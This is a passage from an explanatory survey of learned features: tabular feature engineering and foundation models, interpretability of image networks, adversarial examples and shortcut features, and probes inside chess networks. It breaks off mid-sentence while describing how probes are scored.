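Target encoding made a large difference in a 2016 contest on insurance claims. XGBoost beat 40% of entrants with its built-in treatment of categories and 99% with target encoding, while CatBoost reached the top with only its built-in features. In another insurance contest, the best treatment was to give every category its own column of zeros and ones. This raised the share of entrants beaten from 69% to 99% for XGBoost and from 71% to 97% for CatBoost, so CatBoost's built-in features don't suit every table.

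### Three patterns that models miss

Rebuilding expert solutions for dozens of tables takes too long. In June 2026, Tschalzev and colleagues published TabPrep, an automatic feature generator, which targets three patterns that common models have trouble learning.

The first is arithmetic. One test table records the weights on the two sides of a balance and their distances from the middle. The side with the larger product of weight and distance goes down, so a weight of 3 at distance 4 beats a weight of 2 at distance 5 (12 against 10). A tree has to approximate this rule with many cuts on single columns. TabPrep combines up to three columns, starting with ratios, which are hard to learn, and then adding products, differences and sums. It picks the columns largely at random instead of searching for the best formula, which saves a lot of time.

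The second pattern is an effect that depends on the group a row belongs to. In the simplest case, one category has a higher average outcome than another, which target encoding captures. Sometimes only a combination of categories matters. For example, umbrellas might sell well in Bergen and sun cream in Seville, even if the two cities have the same total sales. In other cases, a number means something different in each group. A salary of 50,000 is 1.25 times the average in an occupation where the average is 40,000, but 0.63 times the average where it is 80,000. TabPrep adds target encodings of combined categories, ratios to the group's average, and each value's rank within its group.

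On artificial tables of 1,000 rows, CatBoost was the only model tested that learned the effects of combined categories without added features. None of the models learned effects that depended on a number's distance from its group's average.

The third pattern is a number that acts as a category. Stores 41 and 42 may be in different countries, but ordinary models tend to treat nearby numbers alike, so they need many examples to learn a separate effect for each store. TabPrep rounds the numbers, joins several columns into one category such as "store 42, Sunday", and applies target encoding to the result.

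### What the generated features gained

The team tested TabPrep on the 51 tables of TabArena with four kinds of model. It tried 200 combinations of settings for each model, the same number as without TabPrep, but a quarter of them included generated features, up to a limit of 2,000 columns. The team used held-out training rows to weight each combination in the final ensemble, so combinations with generated features could get little weight on tables where those features made predictions worse.

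| Model | Elo without TabPrep | Elo with TabPrep | Comparisons won against the plain version | Training time per 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 937 | 1285 | 97% | 4 → 14 minutes |
| LightGBM | 1417 | 1578 | 85% | 7 → 40 minutes |
| TabM | 1425 | 1574 | 82% | 52 → 106 minutes |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 1596 | 1663 | 66% | 34 → 60 minutes |

The linear model gained the most, since it can't compute ratios or combined effects by itself. TabPFN-2.5 gained the least, but the features still moved it ahead of TabPFN-2.6 (1616) and TabICLv2 (1600), the two newest models in the comparison.

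On 24 of the 51 tables, at least one model with TabPrep beat the best earlier score on TabArena. The number falls to 19 when TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2 are included in the comparison. Four new entries would set a few records by luck even if the features were useless, so the consistent gains in the table above are better evidence that the features help than the number of records is.

Added features also make the models in an ensemble more varied, but that explains only part of these gains. LightGBM's score with a single set of default settings also rose, from 1174 to 1375.

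The gains for LightGBM, TabM and TabPFN-2.5 were larger on the 15 tables with 10,000 to 100,000 training rows. On those tables, LightGBM did better than TabPFN-2.5 when both used TabPrep. The researchers suggest that more rows make group averages more reliable and overfitting less likely. When they left out one kind of feature at a time, predictions worsened most without the arithmetic features.

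The team also tried adding the features to every combination of settings instead of a quarter of them. LightGBM still improved on nearly every table, but TabM and TabPFN-2.5 sometimes did worse than without the added features. Many of the added columns are useless on a given table, and Grinsztajn and colleagues had already found that useless columns hurt ordinary networks more than trees.

### Smaller gains for newer models

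Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?*, tested whether pretrained models need such features less as they improve. They ran successive versions of TabPFN and TabICL on 13 small tables from TabArena, eight with categories to predict and five with numbers. They compared 26 transformations with the original columns, though some didn't apply to every table. The transformations included logarithms, binning (replacing a number with the range it falls in), target encoding, feature selection and six variants of TabPrep.

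Each model kept its default settings and received the original and transformed versions of a table on the same 30 splits. For each transformation, the researchers took the median gain over the splits. They then recorded the largest of these medians for each table:

$$B = \max_k\ \operatorname{median}_s\left(\text{score}_{k,s} - \text{score}_{0,s}\right),$$

where *k* is the transformation, *s* is the split, and 0 stands for the original columns.

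For tables where the model predicts a category, the score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores of all categories. A category's F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's predictions of that category that are right, with recall, the share of the category's members that the model finds. The figures below are medians across tables.

| Models | Best gain, earliest version | Best gain, latest version |
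|---|---|---|
| TabPFN versions 1 and 3, predicting categories | 1.21 F1 points | 0.25 F1 points |
| TabICL versions 1 and 2, predicting categories | 0.73 F1 points | 0.10 F1 points |
| TabPFN versions 2 and 3, predicting numbers | 2.06% less error | 0.19% less error |

For every version, the median effect of the applicable transformations was zero or negative. With the newest versions, the six variants of TabPrep lowered macro-F1 by a median of about 1.5 points.

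Even the small gains in the last column are biased upward, because Wu and colleagues picked the best transformation for each table using the same test results they reported. If none of the 26 transformations had any real effect and their measured gains varied independently, the largest gain would still average about two standard deviations above zero. Someone with a new table would have to choose a transformation before seeing the test results, and so would gain less. The selection effect could also create part of the downward trend. If later versions give steadier scores, the largest of the 26 gains would shrink even if no transformation had become less useful.

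The evidence for a decline is moderate. The researchers ran one statistical test for each row of the table above, with p-values between 0.017 and 0.023. Running three tests raises the risk of a false finding. Holm's correction, which limits the risk of even one false finding, multiplies the smallest p-value by three, to 0.0502, just above the usual limit of 0.05. A less strict correction, which limits the expected share of false findings, gives 0.0234. The best gain fell from the first version to the last on only five of the eight tables for TabPFN classification, six of eight for TabICL, and four of five for regression.

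One table shows how feature engineering could become less useful as models improve. The task is to predict how loud aircraft wing sections are in wind-tunnel tests. The full TabPrep reduced the typical error of TabPFN-2.5 from 1.13 to 1.03 decibels. The newer TabPFN-3 had an error of 1.01 with the original columns and 1.02 with TabPrep. It seems to have learned by itself most of what the added features gave the older model.

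### Why the two studies differ

Part of the difference comes from how the researchers used the features. Wu and colleagues applied each transformation every time, with default settings. In the TabPrep study, the models could use combinations without added features, and they averaged over many combinations. When the TabPrep team added features every time, TabPFN-2.5 no longer improved reliably, which fits Wu's results.

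Table size matters too. Wu's tables had about 1,000 training rows or fewer, while TabPrep helped most on tables with more than 10,000. But TabPrep also improved results on the smaller TabArena tables, so size can't be the whole explanation.

The third difference is the model version. The TabPrep team added features to TabPFN-2.5, and Wu also found that added features helped that version on the wing table. Neither study tuned TabPFN-3 with generated features on larger tables, so it is unclear whether they would help the newest models there. LightGBM with TabPrep features still beats Kumo Tabular on large and grouped tables, which suggests that pretrained models have not learned everything these features provide.

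Developers are also using such results to improve pretraining. The TabPrep study found that TabPFN-2.5 handled categorical features with many values poorly, probably because the artificial tables used to pretrain it contained few of them. The *TabPFN-3.5* report describes a table generator that specifically emphasizes such features.

Both studies tested generic transformations, which don't depend on what the columns mean, so neither measures the value of an expert who knows what a particular table is about. TabPrep, for example, would treat height and weight the same way if the columns were called A and B.

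### A data scientist against a graph network

One study did compare hand-engineered features with learned ones, on databases of linked tables. A shop, for example, may keep separate tables for customers, products and purchases, with each purchase linked to a customer and a product. Most models need a single table, so a data scientist has to summarise the purchases as columns for each customer, such as the time since the last purchase. These columns are cross-row features, like the Titanic companions.

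Robinson, Ranjan and colleagues (2024), in *RelBench*, tested a network that learns the summaries instead. It treats every row as a point in a graph and every link between rows as a line. Each point starts with a list of numbers computed from its own columns. The network then updates the list using the points linked to it, roughly as

$$h_v' = \max\Big(0,\ W_1 h_v + W_2 \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u\Big),$$

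where *h<sub>v</sub>* is the list for point *v*, *N*(*v*) is the set of points linked to it, and training sets the weights *W*<sub>1</sub> and *W*<sub>2</sub>. Suppose one number in each purchase's list is 1 if the purchase was recent and 0 otherwise. The sum for a customer is then the number of recent purchases, which is a feature that a data scientist might well have written by hand. A second update brings in information about the products.

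One task described in *RelAgent* (2026) is to predict whether a customer of the clothing chain H&M will make no purchases in the next week. The researchers measured how often a model gives a higher risk to a customer who stops buying than to one who doesn't, where guessing gives 50%. LightGBM reached only 55% with the customer table alone, and the graph network reached 70%. But LightGBM had no purchase data in this test, so the gap is weak evidence about learned features. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026) criticises the use of such weak baselines to show the advantages of graph networks.

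The user study was a fairer comparison. Robinson and colleagues gave 15 tasks to a data scientist with five years of experience in finance. For each task, the data scientist had up to four hours to explore the data, an hour to list promising features, and as long as necessary to write the code. A tuned LightGBM model then made predictions from these features. The graph network used nearly the same settings for every task.

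| | Data scientist with LightGBM | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Average working time per task | 12.3 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Average new lines of code per task | 878 | 56 |

The network matched or beat the data scientist on 11 of the 15 tasks. It did best when predicting categories. On several tasks that involved predicting numbers, the hand-engineered features did better, even though the researchers had added a boosting step to help the network.

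The time saving is large enough to be convincing, though it leaves out the work of building the reusable network code. The accuracy comparison is less convincing because it involved only one data scientist, who could not revise the features after seeing how well they worked. Practitioners usually make such revisions, so *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* treats the result as a reproducible reference point, not as the best that manual features can achieve. Several of the researchers also worked at Kumo.AI, which develops models for linked tables.

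Graph networks have since lost their lead on these databases. TabPFN-Rel, which applies TabPFN to linked tables, now ranks first overall across 21 of the benchmark's tasks, according to the *TabPFN-3.5* report. GraphSAGE, the kind of graph network used in the user study, ranks lower.

### Features proposed by language models

Language models gave poor results when used to engineer features in 2024, though their training on text about medicine, finance and physics might let them supply an expert's knowledge without the 12 hours of work. Küken, Purucker and Hutter (2024), in *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features for Tabular Data*, asked four language models for new features on 27 tables, after removing eight others that at least one of the models seemed to have memorised. They compared the models' features with those of OpenFE, a program that generates many candidates and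 keeps the most useful.

OpenFE's most common operation, used for 13% of its features, was ranking a value within its group. GPT-4o-mini used multiplication for 32% of its features and hardly ever used groups. Features from the two larger language models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, made LightGBM slightly worse on average, while OpenFE's features improved it on 21 of the 27 tables. However, the language models could only apply one operation from a fixed list to one or two columns, so they couldn't write a longer formula from physics or medicine.

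Newer language models do much better when they can write code and test it. *TabFM-Auto* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash the column names and a description of each TabArena table. The language models wrote programs that added features, cleaned the data, chose which labelled rows to show Google's TabFM, and adjusted its predictions. TabFM's weights stayed unchanged. The search tested each change by cross-validation on the training rows and could try up to 96 versions per table.

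The best setup raised TabFM's Elo from 1785 to 2013. An enhanced version of TabFM, which adds generic feature combinations and averages several predictions, reached 1856. The average error fell by only 4 to 5% in the two setups the researchers examined most closely.

The language models' features reduced error more when the columns had clear meanings. On 17 tables whose column names or descriptions identified real quantities, such as clinical or physical measurements, error fell by 7 to 8%. It fell by only 2 to 3% on tables with anonymous or generic columns, where the models had to rely on counts and other statistical features.

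The wing-noise table is one of the clearest cases. Both language models recognised the physics and added a version of the Strouhal number,

$$\text{St} = \frac{f\,d}{U},$$

where *f* is the frequency of the sound, *d* is the thickness of the slow layer of air next to the wing, and *U* is the speed of the air. A frequency of 2,000 Hz with a 3 mm layer and air moving at 60 m/s gives 0.1. So does 1,000 Hz with the same layer at 30 m/s. The feature thus brings together tests that look different in the original columns, much as body mass index does with people of different heights.

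With this and a few related formulas, TabFM's error fell by 17%, from 1.07 to 0.89 decibels. None of Wu's 26 transformations lowered TabPFN-3's error on this table by even 1%. Yet TabPrep can combine three columns, so it probably generated the Strouhal number too, among hundreds of other formulas. The language model's advantage may have been in selecting which few formulas to keep.

Pretrained models other than TabFM also benefited. When Fu and colleagues reused the same programs with TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, without further search, the models' ratings rose by 131 and 143 points. Wu and colleagues had found almost no gain from generic features for these newer versions. Part of the improvement may come from other steps in the programs, such as the choice of labelled rows. *LLM Genetic Feature Engineering* (2026) reports that features evolved with a language model beat earlier automated methods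 and pretrained table models, and that people can still read the formulas.

TabFM-Auto's results may be somewhat too favourable. To save computing time, the researchers searched for a program only once per table, using the training rows of the first split, and then tested that program on every split. The search had therefore already used many of the test rows in the later splits. TabFM-Auto still ranked first when they counted only the first split, so this overlap can't explain its lead.

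Some of the features also used test rows without their labels, as Kaggle contestants do. On a table of Amazon employees' requests for access to resources, the language model's features counted how often people, roles and resources occurred together in the training and test rows. This reduced the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 14.2% to 10.6%. The table came from one of the two Kaggle contests in which expert features had helped the best single model only when the test rows were included. A company that decides on each request as it arrives would not have those future rows.

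Some of the gain may also come from memorization, as it did with GPT-4 on the Titanic data, because people have published good solutions to some of these tables. The researchers blocked internet access during the search, but the language model's training data may already have included those solutions. A private table with well-named columns would better test whether the model can replace an expert.

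## What do image networks learn to detect?

The features that language models add to tables are readable formulas, such as the Strouhal number. An image network's features exist only as weights, so researchers must experiment to learn what each one responds to. In the early layers, they have mostly found patterns that are easy to describe, including some that few people would have proposed. Other units respond to several unrelated things, and networks also use patterns too faint for people to see.

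### Producing an image that activates a unit

A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given image. Researchers can study a unit by collecting the photographs that activate it most, but each photograph contains many things. If the top photographs all show dogs on grass, the unit might respond to dogs, fur or grass.

Feature visualisation produces an image from scratch instead. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), which credits the idea to Erhan, Bengio and others, writes the goal as

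$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ a(\theta, x),$$

where *a* is the activation of the chosen unit, *x* is the image and θ stands for the network's weights. The program starts from random noise and repeats a small step, called gradient ascent:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \nabla_x\, a(\theta, x).$$

Training changes the weights to reduce an error, while visualisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise an activation. The two-weight filter from the section on image recognition subtracts the left pixel from the right one, so its gradient with respect to the pixels is (−1, 1) everywhere. Starting from two grey pixels, (0.5, 0.5), five steps with η = 0.1 lead to (0, 1), a dark pixel followed by a bright one, which is the pattern the filter detects.

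In a deep network, this simple version usually fails. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows that it produces noisy images that activate the unit strongly but look like nothing recognisable. Two common remedies are to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels and to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step. Together they change the goal to something like

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \mathbb{E}_T\big[a(\theta, T(x))\big] - \lambda \sum_{i,j\ \text{neighbours}} (x_i - x_j)^2,$$

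where *T* is the random change and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Noise has large differences between neighbours, so the penalty reduces it. The random changes suppress patterns that work only when they line up exactly with the pixel grid.

The penalty also weakens real edges. If the two pixels in the example differ by *d*, the program now maximises *d* − λ*d*², which is largest at *d* = 1/(2λ). With λ = 1, the difference is only 0.5, so the picture shows a softer edge than the one that activates the filter most. A visualisation therefore depends partly on settings people chose to make it legible.

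A single image can also mislead about what a unit detects. One unit in the 2017 article responded mostly to fur texture, but one visualisation of it seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the program had to produce several different images for the unit, some had no eyes. One photograph that activated the unit showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture to fur.

### From edges to dog heads

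In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University published a related method that started from photographs that strongly activated a unit and ran the network's steps roughly in reverse to show which parts of each photograph had activated it. In a network like the 2012 contest winner, second-layer units responded to corners and combinations of edges, third-layer units to textures such as mesh, and units in later layers to dog faces, birds' legs and whole objects.

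The pictures also showed a problem in the first layer, where many filters detected either very fine or very coarse patterns and few detected anything in between. Zeiler and Fergus made the filters smaller and applied them at more closely spaced positions, which improved accuracy.

Most of the edge detectors in the first layer are Gabor filters, which are short wave patterns that fade out at the sides. People were using Gabor filters long before networks learned them, so the features learned at this level are largely ones people had already designed.

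In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a family of curve-detecting units in later layers of Inception V1, the network that won the 2014 ImageNet contest. Each unit responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular angle, and together the units cover the full circle.

The evidence for these curve detectors includes much more than visualisation. Drawn curves activate the units, while straight lines and sharp corners don't activate them strongly. When a photographed curve rotates, one unit's activation falls as the next one's rises. The weights are also consistent with curve detection, since each detector has positive weights for smaller curve detectors along the path of its arc and negative weights for those that face the opposite way. The researchers also set all the weights by hand, based on their explanation of how the detectors work, and the resulting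 units behaved much like the learned ones. The tests can't rule out that something other than curves occasionally activates these units, but they show that a person could have designed this feature.

### A feature that few people would have proposed

Inception V1 also has units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth, coarse patterns on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) finds 15 of them in a single layer. Each one combines two groups of earlier units, one that responds to fine patterns (*H*) and one that responds to coarse patterns (*L*). In simplified form, a detector for fine detail on the left computes

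$$\max\big(0,\ H_{\text{left}} - H_{\text{right}} + L_{\text{right}} - L_{\text{left}}\big).$$

This helps the network find the edges of objects. In a photograph of a hummingbird, for instance, the feathers are sharp and the background is blurred, so a change in sharpness often marks the bird's outline even where the colours are similar. Eight of the 20 units in the next layer with the strongest connections to these detectors help to detect boundaries. The article reports similar detectors in three other networks, including the 2012 contest winner, about a third of the way through each.

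These detectors are "unintuitive" in the second sense, because they are easy to describe once found but few people would have thought of them. The researchers had not expected to find them.

Mouse brains seem to contain something similar. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, recorded how neurons responded to 5,100 photographs and trained networks to predict those responses. They then used the networks to generate, for each neuron, 20 different images predicted to activate it strongly. When they showed these images to the same mice, the neurons' responses averaged 75% of their response to the single best image, not far from the predicted 85%.

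Many neurons responded to a fixed pattern in one part of their field of view and to a texture in the other, even when that texture was shifted. In about three-quarters of neurons, the texture side favoured finer detail. Ding and colleagues note the close parallel with high-low frequency detectors. They tested the link with object boundaries only on the imitation networks, so the evidence for that link is weaker.

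### Units that respond to unrelated things

Some units respond to several unrelated things. One unit in a later layer of Inception V1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether these share some subtle property, and found that the unit responds separately to whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

Their explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several. Suppose a layer has four units and each feature activates two of them. There are six possible pairs, so the layer can store six features:

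| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Boat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cup | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tree | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clock | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Unit 1 responds to cars, dogs and boats, but the next layer can still detect cars by adding the outputs of units 1 and 2, subtracting 1 and replacing a negative result with zero. This gives 1 for a car and 0 for any other single object. The method fails when a car and a clock appear together, because all four units are then active and all six objects seem to be present. It works best for objects that rarely appear together.

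In Inception V1, one layer has a unit that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixture can't come from an inability to tell them apart.

Mixed units are unintuitive in the third sense. Superposition suggests that much of the confusion comes from studying units one at a time, as one would expect from Bengio and colleagues' account of distributed representations.

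### Separating the mixtures

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features from a layer's activations. It is a small second network, trained to rebuild the list of activations *a* from a longer list of candidate features:

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Here *d<sub>i</sub>* is the pattern of units that stands for feature *i*, *f<sub>i</sub>* is how strongly that feature is present (never below zero), and *b* is a fixed starting point. Training minimises

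$$\Big\lVert a - b - \sum_i f_i\, d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The second term favours explanations that use few features. In the four-unit example, a car gives the activations (1, 1, 0, 0). If all patterns have length one, describing this as "unit 1 and unit 2" adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the second term. A single car pattern adds only √2, or about 1.41, so the autoencoder can reduce the term by learning that pattern. If cars and clocks always appeared together, the autoencoder could not distinguish them from other pairs that activate all four units.

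*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied this method to the first five layers that Olah's team had studied, with two to eight times as many candidate features as units. The original family of curve detectors had gaps at some angles, and the autoencoder found features that filled several of them. The network had been detecting those curves with combinations of units rather than single units.

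Gorton also examined a unit that responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it into two ordinary curve detectors and a third that still responded to both angles. With a larger λ, the third shrank and the other two grew, so the outcome depends partly on the researcher's choice of λ. Gorton presents these results as examples, not as a systematic test.

Later studies measured the separation over many units. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to CLIP, an OpenAI network that matches images with captions. It scores each unit by how similar the images that activate it are, as judged by a separate network. Autoencoders produced more units with a single meaning when they had more candidate features and when fewer of those features were active at once.

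*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) improved the results on a smaller image network by changing the training error to give more weight to features with a single meaning. It scored each feature by the share of its top images that belong to the same class. This works for a dog detector but would undervalue a curve detector, because curves occur in every class. Researchers have also begun to use sparse autoencoders in training, and *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) uses them to adapt CLIP to new tasks.

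### How far can visualisations be trusted?

An image that looks meaningful may still tell people little about how a unit behaves. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants studied some images that activated a unit of Inception V1 strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

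Participants were right 82% of the time when guided by synthetic images and 92% of the time when guided by ordinary photographs. They also answered almost four seconds faster with photographs. Accuracy was still higher with photographs when participants saw only one image (73% against 65%). Experts did no better than beginners.

Visualisations carry information, but the simpler method carries more, at least for predicting responses to photographs. The test can't show whether participants understood what causes the activation. If a unit responds to fur and most furry animals in the photographs stand on grass, a participant who looks for grass will often be right. The 2017 article gives this problem as the main reason for producing images from scratch.

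Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. In one example, a unit *F* responds to feathers and a unit *D* to doughnuts. The researchers added a detector *E* that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images, and combined the three:

$$A = \max\big(0,\ F - k(1 - E)\big) + \max\big(0,\ D - kE\big),$$

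where *k* is a large number. For a photograph, the second term is zero and *A* equals *F*, so the new unit detects feathers. During visualisation, the first term is zero and *A* equals *D*, so the picture shows a doughnut. Doing this to every unit in Inception V1's last layer lowered its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. An inspector who relied on the pictures would be completely misled.

Such circuits have to be built deliberately, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered network. They compared its activations for a visualisation of a class, such as "cat", with its activations for real photographs of that class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and two photographs of different classes score 0. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, so the visualisation activated the "cat" output largely by a different route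 from real cat photographs.

They also proved that knowing which images activate a unit most and least isn't enough to predict its response to all the images in between, unless one already knows a lot about the unit. They recommend using visualisations to suggest explanations but not to confirm them.

That criticism weakens claims based only on pictures, especially claims about late layers. It matters less for curve detectors, because the experiments with drawn curves and hand-set weights test the explanation independently.

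### Useful patterns that people can't see

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these alterations change features that predict the correct class well but that people don't use. Many researchers had regarded the misclassifications as a malfunction.

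Their definitions cover the case of two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and a feature *f* scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if this stays true when an opponent makes the worst allowed change δ to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

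A useful, non-robust feature helps predict an image's class, but small, deliberate changes to the image can make it misleading. For example, suppose each of 3,000 pixels varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and its average is 0.05 higher in one class and 0.05 lower in the other. A single pixel barely helps predict the class, but the sign of the pixels' sum gives the right class about 99.7% of the time. If an opponent moves every pixel by 0.1, a tenth of its standard deviation, toward the other class, the sum gives the wrong class about 99.7% of the time.

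To find out whether networks use such features on real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

1. They trained a network on ordinary labelled images.
2. They chose a new class for each training image and changed the pixels slightly until the network gave that class as its answer.
3. They relabelled the image with the new class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "frog".
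4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

To a person, the new training labels look simply wrong. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test photographs for CIFAR-10 and for a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
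| Changed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, same new class for every image of an old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the last row, every dog picture might have the label "frog", so a network that learned the visible shapes would classify real dogs as frogs and score close to zero. The 43.7% must come mostly from the faint patterns added in step 2.

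### Replies to the experiment

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that the changes in step 2 might add faint traces of features that people do use, such as a frog's outline. He found that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy when the new class was random. This is less of a problem for the last row of the table, where the traces would have to compete with clearly visible features of another class.

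Preetum Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples don't involve useful features. He altered images in ways that fooled one network but not others, and a network trained on the altered images did not learn to classify ordinary ones. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that useful, non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often adversarial changes to images alter real features of the data and how often they exploit quirks of one network. They compared the attacked network with four copies trained from different random starting weights. If a change affects the copies too, it probably alters a real feature, and if not, it probably exploits a quirk. Very small changes often exploited quirks, while larger ones mostly altered features.

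Crawford and colleagues applied random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to their adversarial images. About 95% of the ordinary adversarial images kept the false label, but 86% of those designed to fool only one network returned to the correct label.

People may also notice these patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images. When they chose from a list of labels, their accuracy was well above chance for most of the images.

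Among the findings on image networks, useful, non-robust features come closest to the first sense of "unintuitive", a pattern that no ordinary words describe. But a feature is non-robust if a small change to the image can easily reverse it, so some non-robust features, perhaps fine fur texture, might still be easy to describe.

### Texture and shape

People mostly recognise objects by shape. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and a different group of colleagues tested whether networks do the same, using images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They counted how often the answer matched the shape, out of all answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Other researchers have since used the same test on newer models:

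| Who or what classified the images | Answers that matched the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 96% |
| The 2012 contest winner | 43% |
| Inception V1 | 31% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ordinary ImageNet | 22% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet repainted in random styles | 81% |
| Vision transformer with 22 billion weights (2023) | 87% |
| Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier (2023) | 99% |

Repainting the training images made texture useless as a clue, and the same architecture then relied on shape. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training images, and the newer models show that learned features don't have to favor texture.

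The test forces a choice between two clues that rarely conflict in ordinary photographs. In 2025 Tom Burgert and colleagues instead weakened shape, texture and colour separately and measured how much accuracy fell. They concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape (short pieces of outline), not texture. Both results could be true if these networks make little use of an object's overall outline.

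Texture is easy to describe and unsurprising as a clue, since people can easily tell an elephant's skin from a cat's fur. Only the degree to which the networks relied on it was unexpected, so the finding supports at most a weak version of the second sense.

### Why a useful feature may fail on other data

Some learned features recur in many networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four architectures. They also found some of the same early features in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. Other features reflect the particular photographs a network was trained on. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, and Inception V1, which was trained on it, has many units for fur, snouts and dog heads.

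A feature that occurs in every collection of images can still predict different things in each, because its usefulness is an average over a particular source of images. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of cows and camels, with 90% of the cows on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. Let *y* be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let *f* be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The feature's usefulness, the average of *yf*, is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In a second collection, where half the cows and half the camels are on grass, its usefulness is zero. If most of the cows are on sand and most of the camels are on grass, its usefulness is negative, and a network that relies on it does worse than guessing.

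As with grouped tables, randomly splitting the first collection into training and test sets would not reveal the problem. Adversarial examples are an extreme case, in which an opponent chooses the new images so that the feature predicts the wrong label.

John Zech and colleagues found a real case in 2018, when they trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new ones from the hospitals that supplied the training data. Networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, so signs of where an X-ray was taken helped to predict the disease within the original data. Those signs were no help in judging whether a patient at a new hospital was ill.

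## What have researchers found inside chess networks?

Chess programmers spent decades writing exact formulas for features such as mobility and king safety, so researchers can test whether a network that was never given those formulas computes something similar. This is harder with images, because nobody has a formula for "dog". Researchers have found many of the hand-written chess features inside AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. They have also found signs that Leela's network looks several moves ahead without a search, and ideas in AlphaZero that grandmasters tend to miss. They still can't explain much of what these networks compute.

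### How a probe works

A probe is a simple model trained to read a named concept from a network's inner activations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for human concepts in a network trained only by playing against itself. The network has 20 main layers, and each outputs 16,384 numbers, 256 for every square of the board.

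They treated a concept as any formula that turns a position into a number. One simple concept equals 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many others came from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, including mobility, threats and the total score, and the researchers wrote 116 more themselves. They then did the following:

1. They took positions from 100,000 human games and used the formula to compute the concept's value *c* in each.
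2. They ran the positions through AlphaZero's network and recorded one layer's activations, *z*.
3. On up to 100,000 positions, they fitted a weighted sum of the activations to predict *c*.
4. They tested the probe on other positions.
5. They repeated this for every layer and for versions of the network saved during training.

For a concept with numerical values, fitting the probe means finding the weights *w* and constant *b* that minimise

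$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w^\top z_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert w\rVert_1 + |b|\right).$$

The second term adds up the absolute values of the weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero. The probe can then use only a small part of the layer, so it has little capacity to compute the concept itself.

The researchers scored each probe by the share of variation it explained:

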